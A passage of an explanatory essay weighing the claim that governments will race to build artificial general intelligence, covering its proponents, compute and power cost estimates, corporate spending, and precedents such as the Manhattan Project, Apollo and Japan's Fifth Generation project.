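# A government-led race to build artificial general intelligence: how plausible it is and what political obstacles it faces

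## The claim that governments will race to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models today, and several of them aim to build AGI. Since about 2010, a number of philosophers, researchers and officials have argued that governments will take over this work and race one another to finish it, because AGI would be so expensive and so important to national security. They usually expect the race to be between the United States and China, and compare such government projects to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

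Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Many writers expect AGI to lead directly to superintelligence, because they think an AGI would take over AI research and design better successors, which would design better ones in turn. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but it requires more chips and electricity, so AGI might be too expensive to fund privately.

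The claim contains four propositions:

1. AGI needs resources on the scale of a great national effort.
2. Governments will therefore lead the work.
3. Military planners will direct the design.
4. Rival governments can settle the resulting race politically, or (on the gloomier version) they cannot.

Any one of these propositions could easily be true without the others. A state might take over to keep the work secret, even if AGI were cheap. A company might spend as much as a state and stay independent, and a government might pay for everything while engineers decided what to build. The "therefore" in the second proposition is also weaker than it looks, since the writers who popularized the claim argued mostly from security and used cost as a supporting point.

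### From West Point to Congress

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asked what might stop an intelligence explosion. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or gains in one ability might not carry over to others. He thought the most serious obstacle was that people might choose not to build the systems that would cause one, even if they could. Governments could block the research by legal, financial or military means. In a footnote, Chalmers reported that he had discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because stopping domestic research would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. Chalmers added that, by this reasoning, one might expect an arms race once the stakes became clear.

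Chalmers's account is thin evidence because it describes an informal conversation at one academy about whether a government would forbid the technology. By his account, nobody there concluded that the government would build it. The cadets' reasoning has lasted, however. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that current and former White House insiders considered losing America's lead to China a bigger danger than the risks of AI itself. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warned that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. Sacks started from much the same premise as the cadets but argued for leaving companies alone, so fear of a rival does not by itself lead to a state project.

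Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that a lead in AI might turn into overwhelming military advantage, and that an arms race could then give states a reason to pursue even dangerous research. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the reduction of suffering, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that the militaries of powerful countries would have to be very naive to let private AI research continue indefinitely. He wrote that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already ahead of them in secret. He cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof that the US government could do such work. He also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected governments to put more resources into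 superhuman AI than any private company could once they became serious about it.

Tomasik allowed three exceptions:

- A breakthrough might come so suddenly that no government saw it coming.
- The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though he expected better surveillance to make this harder.
- They might move to a safe haven, a country where no government could take them over, though he thought other states might prevent that.

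In each of these cases, a laboratory stays private only because the state doesn't notice it or can't control it. The list omits a government that knows exactly what a company is doing and has the power to seize it, but prefers to be a customer. Tomasik partly acknowledged this possibility in his conclusion, which was less strict than his argument. He wrote that governments would control AI development, "or at least partner closely with Google".

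Tomasik was unsure about a political settlement. He thought that better verification (checking that other states keep an agreement), stronger international institutions and more trade, among other things, might help. But he also cited Ted Greenwood, a scholar of arms control, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik thought the best hope might be some form of global unification. Still, he thought a race among governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. A friend had warned him that writing about the subject could start the race sooner, but he judged the risk small because the basic idea was already in popular films.

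Tomasik was more skeptical in his longer essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He expected AI to spread through society in small steps, because computing power limits what any single team can do, and thought a government takeover like the Manhattan Project would "perhaps" happen along the way. He also doubted that the first country to build superintelligence would use it to destroy its competitors, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. This matters for the security argument, which is strongest if a short lead decides everything.

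In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to change course as abruptly as it did in the 2020 pandemic. In late February of that year hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. In his scenario, AI models would keep improving until leading scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. There would be a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start to ask whether the country needed a Manhattan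 Project for AGI. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why companies could not build AGI alone. He thought that no private firm could keep a determined intelligence service from stealing its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He expected that safety decisions would have to be made quickly, on ambiguous evidence and with a rival close behind, and that only a government could enforce a nonproliferation regime afterwards. These arguments rest on the premise of another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail", that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and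 military advantage.

Most of these are reasons why a state *ought* to step in, but Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction that one would. To base that prediction on these reasons, he had to assume that officials would come to agree with him in time to act, though he conceded that they would be late and clumsy. The period he gave began only at the end of 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

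He also came closer than the others to the third proposition, about military design. He wrote that the project would be "integrally a defense project", with civilian uses to follow once the initial danger had passed. But this concerns who would command the project, and leaves open whether officers or researchers would decide how the system works. He expected the researchers to come from the existing companies, and had in mind a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the state orders and pays and a private firm does the engineering.

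The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The USCC recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress have the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority a US government order can carry, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before those of other customers.

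Despite the talk of a Manhattan Project, the Commission proposed very large contracts and priority treatment, neither of which would transfer a laboratory to the state. It also defined AGI loosely, as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part of that definition is AGI as most people use the term, while the second is close to superintelligence, so a programme could achieve the first and still be far from the second. The recommendation shows that the claim had persuaded a bipartisan panel, but the Commission can only advise, so its support falls short of government action.

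### The objection that AGI is an input

One can grant Aschenbrenner that investment will go on multiplying, that this will be enough for AGI and that armies will come to depend on it, and still reject his conclusion. Electricity meets the same conditions. It spread fast, it gave enormous power to those who had it, and every tank and missile relies on it or on factories that run on it. There was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private firms developed most of it and governments bought what they needed. Steel and computing followed roughly the same course. (The internet, which sometimes appears on this list, belongs there less comfortably, since the Pentagon paid for its forerunner.)

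States could be mere customers because the military secrets lay in the last few steps of production, which governments guard while leaving the earlier ones open. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the particular engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees almost everything from the raw material onwards. If AGI turns out to be a general input to thousands of products, a defence ministry can buy it like anyone else, combine it with secret data, tools and plans, and protect only those. That would be far cheaper than nationalising an industry and would keep the secrets just as well.

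In 2024 there was decent evidence that much of a model's useful ability came from what a buyer added to it. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, but it solved between 14% and 23% after a start-up built it into an agent program called Devin.

One persuasive reply is that frontier AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point. Training needs scarce chips in very large data centres, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium. The trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so a state that wants to deny AGI to a rival has a reason to guard it.

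The other reply is the case of Anthropic's model Mythos. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts how Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyber operations, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Mythos is a general-purpose model, so if its developer thinks it too dangerous to sell freely, the danger cannot come only from secret additions that a military makes later. But a private company built Mythos and chose who could have it, so the case is much stronger evidence for state interest in the release of models than for state production of them.

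The dispute is about how much a buyer must add to a general model before it can do serious military work, and about timing. If the first AI to alarm governments can already do AI research, and many groups have enough chips and published methods by then, seizing one laboratory might gain a government a year. If AI that can do most ordinary jobs arrives several years before AI that can do research, governments would have time to bring the largest computing centres under control, and something like Aschenbrenner's project becomes much easier to imagine.

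### Degrees of state control

Some of the disagreement is only about what "nationalisation" means. The essay in The Cairo Review treats it as a question of who has custody of a model, who may release it and who makes the final decision, with formal seizure at the far end of a range. That range can be divided into four levels.

| Rung | What the state has |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on advanced models and large computing clusters, test results, notice of incidents |
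| Conditional permission | A say over training runs, over releases and over who may use high-risk models |
| Operational integration | Classified development, companies that depend on defence contracts, power to direct computing capacity, secure sites |
| Ownership | The company itself, or its assets |

Nationalisation in the strict sense, where the state owns the company, is the strongest form of government control. Under soft nationalisation, the state controls a private company through contracts, reporting duties, access rights and release conditions, without owning it. The essay's author expects Washington to increase its control in stages and to consider ownership only if weaker measures fail or a crisis intervenes. A takeover would raise constitutional, liability and intellectual-property questions that nobody could resolve quickly.

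"Government-led" can refer to any of the upper three rungs. Its plainest meaning is an effort to build AGI that a state starts, pays for or commands, whoever owns the laboratories. This covers ownership and most of operational integration. Conditional permission is a borderline case, because a government that can veto releases will influence what companies build without having set out to build anything itself.

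The confiscation Tomasik describes would be state ownership, and the close partnership he gives as a fallback would be operational integration. Aschenbrenner expected operational integration and thought literal nationalisation possible. The Commission's contracts and priority ratings also count as operational integration. The objection from electricity is mainly an argument against state control of the whole supply chain, and those who make it expect armed forces to be major customers of AI companies. Aschenbrenner and his critics could therefore each claim that a large defence contract in 2028 proved them right. To decide between them, one would need to know whether the state had taken control of the general model, its weights and its researchers, or only of the military systems that run on it.

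Ownership is an even less reliable guide in China. According to The Cairo Review, the state there can use licensing, party bodies inside firms and the allocation of computing power to make a private laboratory serve national goals, and an outright takeover could drive away the researchers who make the laboratory valuable.

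## Cost estimates: does AGI need a state's resources?

The proposition about cost is the easiest of the four to test with numbers. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large an effort the United States could make. It was published through Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. In the hypothetical project, the US government starts the work, private companies' chips come under one organisation, and spending reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. Berg and Ho assumed that money and political support would be available and looked for physical limits.

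They estimated a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote. They thought such a project would bring AI scaling forward by about two years.

### From a share of GDP to a training run

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger sum and priced it in Nvidia's H100 chip, which provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. The calculation then runs as follows:

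1. The project spends $244 billion in each of three years, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, so three years of spending buy as much as 3.99 years would at first-year prices.
3. All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. They achieve 40% of their theoretical speed.
5. They use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of the 16-bit arithmetic in the price figure.

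0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A smaller budget would change the result only modestly. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both historical programmes at about 0.4% of GDP a year, while Berg and Ho's 0.8% is for the whole of NASA at its peak. Halving the budget would halve the compute in the training run, but the compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the difference amounts to only about six months of growth.

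Berg and Ho also estimated the number from the supply side. They projected Nvidia's sales to American companies, added the hardware already in place, and arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents (H100e, the unit Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses for the computing power of all makes of chip). The leading supercomputers of the time had somewhat more than 100,000 chips each, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Berg and Ho wrote that 27 million H100e would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 40% efficiency of their first calculation, the figure is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, a minor difference that fits their headline better.

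The source of the chips matters more. The second route extrapolates from what private customers were going to buy anyway, about $230 billion a year, which is nearly what a project with Apollo's share of GDP would spend. All 27 million chips are therefore ones the market would have bought without the project. The project gets ahead of the trend by using everyone's chips for one training run.

### The power figure

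Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, somewhat more than New York City's average consumption. Their estimate looks too low. The inputs they list in a note are 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, a 10% overhead, energy efficiency that improves by 40% a year, and "utilization of 0.4".

The last input, 40% utilisation, makes the power estimate too low. In training, it means that chips do 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory, largely because they spend time waiting for data. Chips still use much of their rated power while waiting, and the power supply has to be able to meet peak demand. Without the 40% factor, the same inputs give 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 GW.

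Data from real data centres support the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI 1.9 GW of capacity and about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW per H100e. At that rate, 27 million H100e would need about 30 GW. If the chips were all two years newer and efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, they would still need about 15 GW. Prices imply a similar capacity. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for nearly 15 GW.

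Berg and Ho assumed, as the hardest case, that the whole training run happens in one place. They pointed to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which would cover a 7.4 GW run but less than half of an 18.5 GW one. Alternatively, they suggested expanding planned data centres at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, which they thought residents would barely notice. At 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%, enough for residents of Pennsylvania to notice.

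Berg and Ho priced power stations with 7.4 GW of capacity at about $8 billion. At that rate, 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, still only a twelfth of one year's budget. Time is the tighter constraint, since power stations above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. A project could spread the training run over several sites, which would make the power easier to find but the engineering harder.

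On current trends, a single site of this size is also years away. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a target of about 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That is a twentieth of what the project would need. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. If Colossus 2 reached its target at the end of 2026, the largest site would reach 27 million H100e in mid-2029 at that pace.

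### Trial runs, Taiwan and politics

Berg and Ho acknowledged several other weaknesses. Companies don't scale up a thousandfold in one step. They do smaller training runs first to find out what breaks, and each has to finish before the next can begin, so extra money does little to shorten the sequence. Berg and Ho suspected this was partly why GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, took more time and human effort than expected.

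GPT-4.5 also disappointed many people. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI then broke with its practice of making each GPT model about a hundred times larger than the last. Experiments need chips too. Epoch AI estimates that they took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, whereas Berg and Ho's project uses every chip for the final run for 100 days.

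Nobody has publicly come near 10²⁹ FLOP since. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025. Companies disclose little about their biggest models, so there may be larger ones. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, as Epoch AI currently estimates, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029. With fourfold growth, it would reach that level late that year. The hypothetical project, finishing at the end of 2027, would have been between fifteen months and two years ahead. A project that began in 2027 and needed the same three years of purchases would keep little of that lead unless it took over chips that companies had bought in the meantime.

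A war over Taiwan might push Washington into such a project, but it would also leave very few chips to buy. Nvidia depends on Taiwanese factories, and Apricitas notes that even the computers the United States imports from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips. AI chips also depend on a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, which the Federal Reserve (2026) describes as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. If the war cut these supplies, $244 billion would be of limited use. The government could still requisition the chips already in American data centres, but that would require legal power more than money.

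Berg and Ho also assume political support, starting with a government that has already decided on a project and keeps funding it for three years. Their calculation can show that the country could afford the project, but not that anyone in Washington would want it.

It also doesn't estimate the cost of AGI, because nobody knows whether 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough. By at least one employer's standard, the best models of late 2026 still fall short in ordinary office work. In November, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff, and that none met its standard for an employee.

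### What companies already spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are outspending all of these hypothetical budgets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the plans they had announced by the end of October and got $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. As a share of GDP, that is six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times Apollo's. Berg and Ho's project would take three years to spend about as much ($732 billion). Fitzgerald thinks the companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

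This comparison is imperfect. The four companies are rivals, while a national project would have one owner. Much of the money also has little to do with frontier AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, its cloud division, which serves all kinds of customers, accounted for $51.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that only about 70% of the big cloud companies' capital spending happens in the United States, whereas a national security project would presumably stay in the country.

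The gap is much smaller on a stricter measure. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, put the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle at about 2% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, got about 0.8% for the same quarter by counting only AI-related investment in data centres, computers and networking inside the country. That is twice the Manhattan Project's peak share and the same as NASA's. The share has probably risen since, because by Fitzgerald's totals the four companies spent over 50% more in the third quarter than in the first.

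| Yardstick | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion (today's equivalent) | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion (today's equivalent) | 0.8% |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% |
| AI-related investment inside the US, early 2026 | about $250 billion | about 0.8% |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | under 0.2% |

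The last row is perhaps the fairest match, since it compares one project with one developer. OpenAI spends about 40% of the Manhattan Project's equivalent, but it rents most of its computers, so its spending isn't strictly comparable with a budget for buying them. Single training runs cost far less. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only the hardware and energy the run itself used up. Chessen and Martell had thought models might cost $100 billion to train by 2027.

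AGI may well need resources on the scale of a major national effort. American investment in AI has already reached that scale, so far without producing AGI. But a state doesn't necessarily have to supply the resources. If Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027 is right, four companies will have spent about $1.7 trillion in two years, approaching the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected from Congress, though only part of the companies' spending is for AI.

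The chips for Berg and Ho's project probably also exist by now. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in that year. Sales have since grown about 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72%. On those figures, the United States passed 27 million H100e during 2026, more than a year before the project's deadline, though the chips belong to many different owners.

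A public contribution on the scale of past government projects would add proportionally less as companies spend more. Adding $244 billion to a trillion would buy perhaps a quarter more compute, or about two months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. If it all went to one developer, the same money would be five times OpenAI's budget, so it could still change which developer leads.

### When a state might have to pay

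Investors might stop funding frontier AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that frontier models can earn back their costs, because each model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. They add that the best models are similar, which keeps prices down, and that Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the markets, Schneier and Sanders want the government to run the companies' research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a water or power utility. They note that Congress already manages a $200 billion research portfolio, and that frontier AI is arguably missing from it.

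Full nationalisation along the lines Schneier and Sanders suggest would hardly be a race to build AGI. They call AGI a fanciful and antisocial goal and want to limit the resources used for training. A government that followed their advice would probably spend less on frontier models than private owners had.

Lenders have been generous. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. The largest part, $34.5 billion, goes to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5%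 interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Another $15.2 billion finances five data centres, where Google guarantees the rent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

For now, suppliers give those guarantees, though a government could have done so. But the suppliers depend on the same boom as the borrower, so if AI revenue fell far short of expectations, Anthropic and its guarantors could get into financial trouble together. Google's free cash flow (the cash left after investment) was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Fitzgerald reports that the four big spenders' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the largest technology companies lost almost $900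 billion in market value after their quarterly results.

So far the companies have kept borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027.

It is also unclear why a crash would lead to a race. If investors left because AI didn't earn enough, officials would have less reason to think AGI was close. To start a race anyway, they would have to believe the technology had a military value that its sales didn't reflect.

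Private money could run out even if AI goes well, because costs keep growing. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers may use up the spare chips in the world market within a few years. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would take annual spending to $4 trillion, about 13% of US GDP. A state could take over at that point only by spending at wartime levels, since a programme the size of Apollo would add very little.

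The need for power and permits is a better reason than cost for the state to step in. Sites with a grid connection, permits and equipment are scarce, and Anthropic's partners worked with several developers at once to assemble enough of them. Berg and Ho expected a national project to rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could use it to move a project to the front of the queue for equipment while the company still paid for everything.

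That leaves pooling rivals' chips, which Berg and Ho thought would by itself multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring scaling forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later figures imply slightly less. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If compute grows fourfold a year, pooling it all would bring scaling forward by eleven months. But about half of OpenAI's compute serves its roughly one billion users, so the government would have to shut down ChatGPT to gain the full eleven months.

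A government that merged the laboratories would not get many chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government that wanted to pool it would have to deal with them. Companies already pool some compute by contract. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A state could also force unwilling owners to share their chips.

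### If the price keeps falling

All of these figures concern the frontier, and the cost of matching an existing capability falls quickly. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and better methods get more out of the same chips. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an ability becomes cheap to acquire once one of these models has it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and matched what the leading closed models could do six to seven months earlier. A government that could wait that long would pay only to run such a model.

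If AGI follows the same pattern, the first system might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a similar one might cost far less soon afterwards. High costs would then keep other countries out only briefly, and a state that just wanted to have AGI could let someone else pay for the first. But anyone who thinks a six-month lead could decide a war would want the state to fund the most advanced systems year after year. Their argument depends on the value of a short lead, which cost estimates don't measure.

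The low costs of developers who follow the leaders also don't show that the first AGI will be cheap to build. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the output of their models, so their costs are low partly because the leaders have already spent heavily.

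## What earlier state programmes achieved and who set their design

A government that paid for AGI would still have to decide what to build and whose technical judgement to follow. The usual precedents are the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Strategic Computing programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, are less famous, but they aimed at machine intelligence. The Soviet bomb project also shows how a rival caught up.

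| Programme | Goal | Private market for the product | Who chose the technical route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | None | Mostly scientists, inside an Army organisation | Two types of bomb by 1945 |
| Soviet bomb project, 1945–49 | The same bomb | None | Political leaders, who wanted a copy of the American design | First test four years after Hiroshima |
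| Apollo, 1960–73 | People on the Moon and safely back | None for Moon flights | NASA's engineers | Six landings |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers designed for AI | Large and growing | Officials and researchers at a state-backed institute | Research and training, few sales |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence, with three military uses | Large and growing | DARPA's managers | Useful parts, no machine intelligence |

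### The Manhattan Project

In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb. He gave final approval in December 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers ran the work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion by 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate for the years to 1944 was about $148 million. About 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*. If that is right, roughly one American in 220 worked on it.

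Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, later wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding without knowing what it was buying. Such secrecy would be hard to repeat in an AGI project, because the companies involved report to shareholders and their data centres can be seen from the road.

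The Army's main contribution to the Manhattan Project was practical support. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how Army engineers, military police, signallers and counterintelligence units built and guarded the secret towns where the scientists worked, and argues that the Army could do something similar for AI. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the project, also made some decisions that shaped the science, including choosing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos. Groves had planned to put the scientists there in uniform, but several whom Oppenheimer wanted refused, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

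Inside the laboratory, physicists largely decided how the bomb would work. In 1944 they found that reactor-made plutonium would start to react too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer then reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a method that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Groves could approve or refuse funding, but he depended on the physicists to tell him what was wrong and what might fix it.

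Scientists had much less say over the bomb's use. In 1945, the Franck Report, written by a group of physicists in Chicago, argued against using it in war, partly because they foresaw an arms race. Leo Szilard, one of the first to see that a bomb was possible, gathered about 70 signatures for a petition that the United States should use it only if Japan had refused to surrender. Neither appeal stopped the bombing. The scientists were also divided, since a panel that included Oppenheimer had advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

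The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but that fear turned out to be unfounded. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina call the German project "a dud" that was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended. The Allies did not know this in 1942, but by late 1944 their intelligence teams in Europe had found good evidence of it. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos because of the German failure. The first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the bomb could be used against Japan, and officials had $2 billion in spending to justify, so there is little reason to expect that better news about Germany would have stopped the project.

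### The Soviet bomb

Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had already supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists believed they could design a lighter and more powerful one, but Stalin and Beria wanted the design they knew would work. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was therefore nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The physicists tested their own design two years later.

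A police chief overruled scientists on the design of a weapon. He could do so fairly safely because the Americans had already shown that their design worked, an advantage that the first country to build a weapon doesn't have.

The Soviet test surprised Washington, where the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. But even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed from Roosevelt's tentative approval to their first test. It still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need suitable chips to run the model but would not have to train it again, so the Soviet case probably overstates how long a leader in AI could stay ahead after a successful theft.

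### Apollo

Apollo's purpose was political from the start. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) recounts that President Kennedy wanted a bold technological project in 1961 to restore American prestige. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested removing salt from seawater, which could have improved health around the world. Kennedy answered that Wiesner was a great scientist but a lousy politician, and chose the Moon. Congress agreed to fund the programme after the Soviet Union put the first person into space.

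NASA, a civilian agency, then chose how to reach the Moon. Its engineers settled on a small lander that would separate from a larger craft in lunar orbit. Wiesner objected to this too and lost again. The programme cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and made six landings between 1969 and 1972.

Apollo shows that a state can run a technological race in public, with civilians in charge and private contractors building the machines. It also shows that a state's commitment can fade quickly. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A government can tolerate a falling budget more easily when it knows what remains to be done, but an AGI project might have no agreed finishing point.

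### The Fifth Generation

Governments first raced to build machine intelligence in the 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for AI, with machine translation as one of the main motives. Its researchers, many of them on loan from electronics companies, chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. They designed special parallel computers to run such programs, but customers mostly bought ordinary workstations, which were cheaper and kept getting faster.

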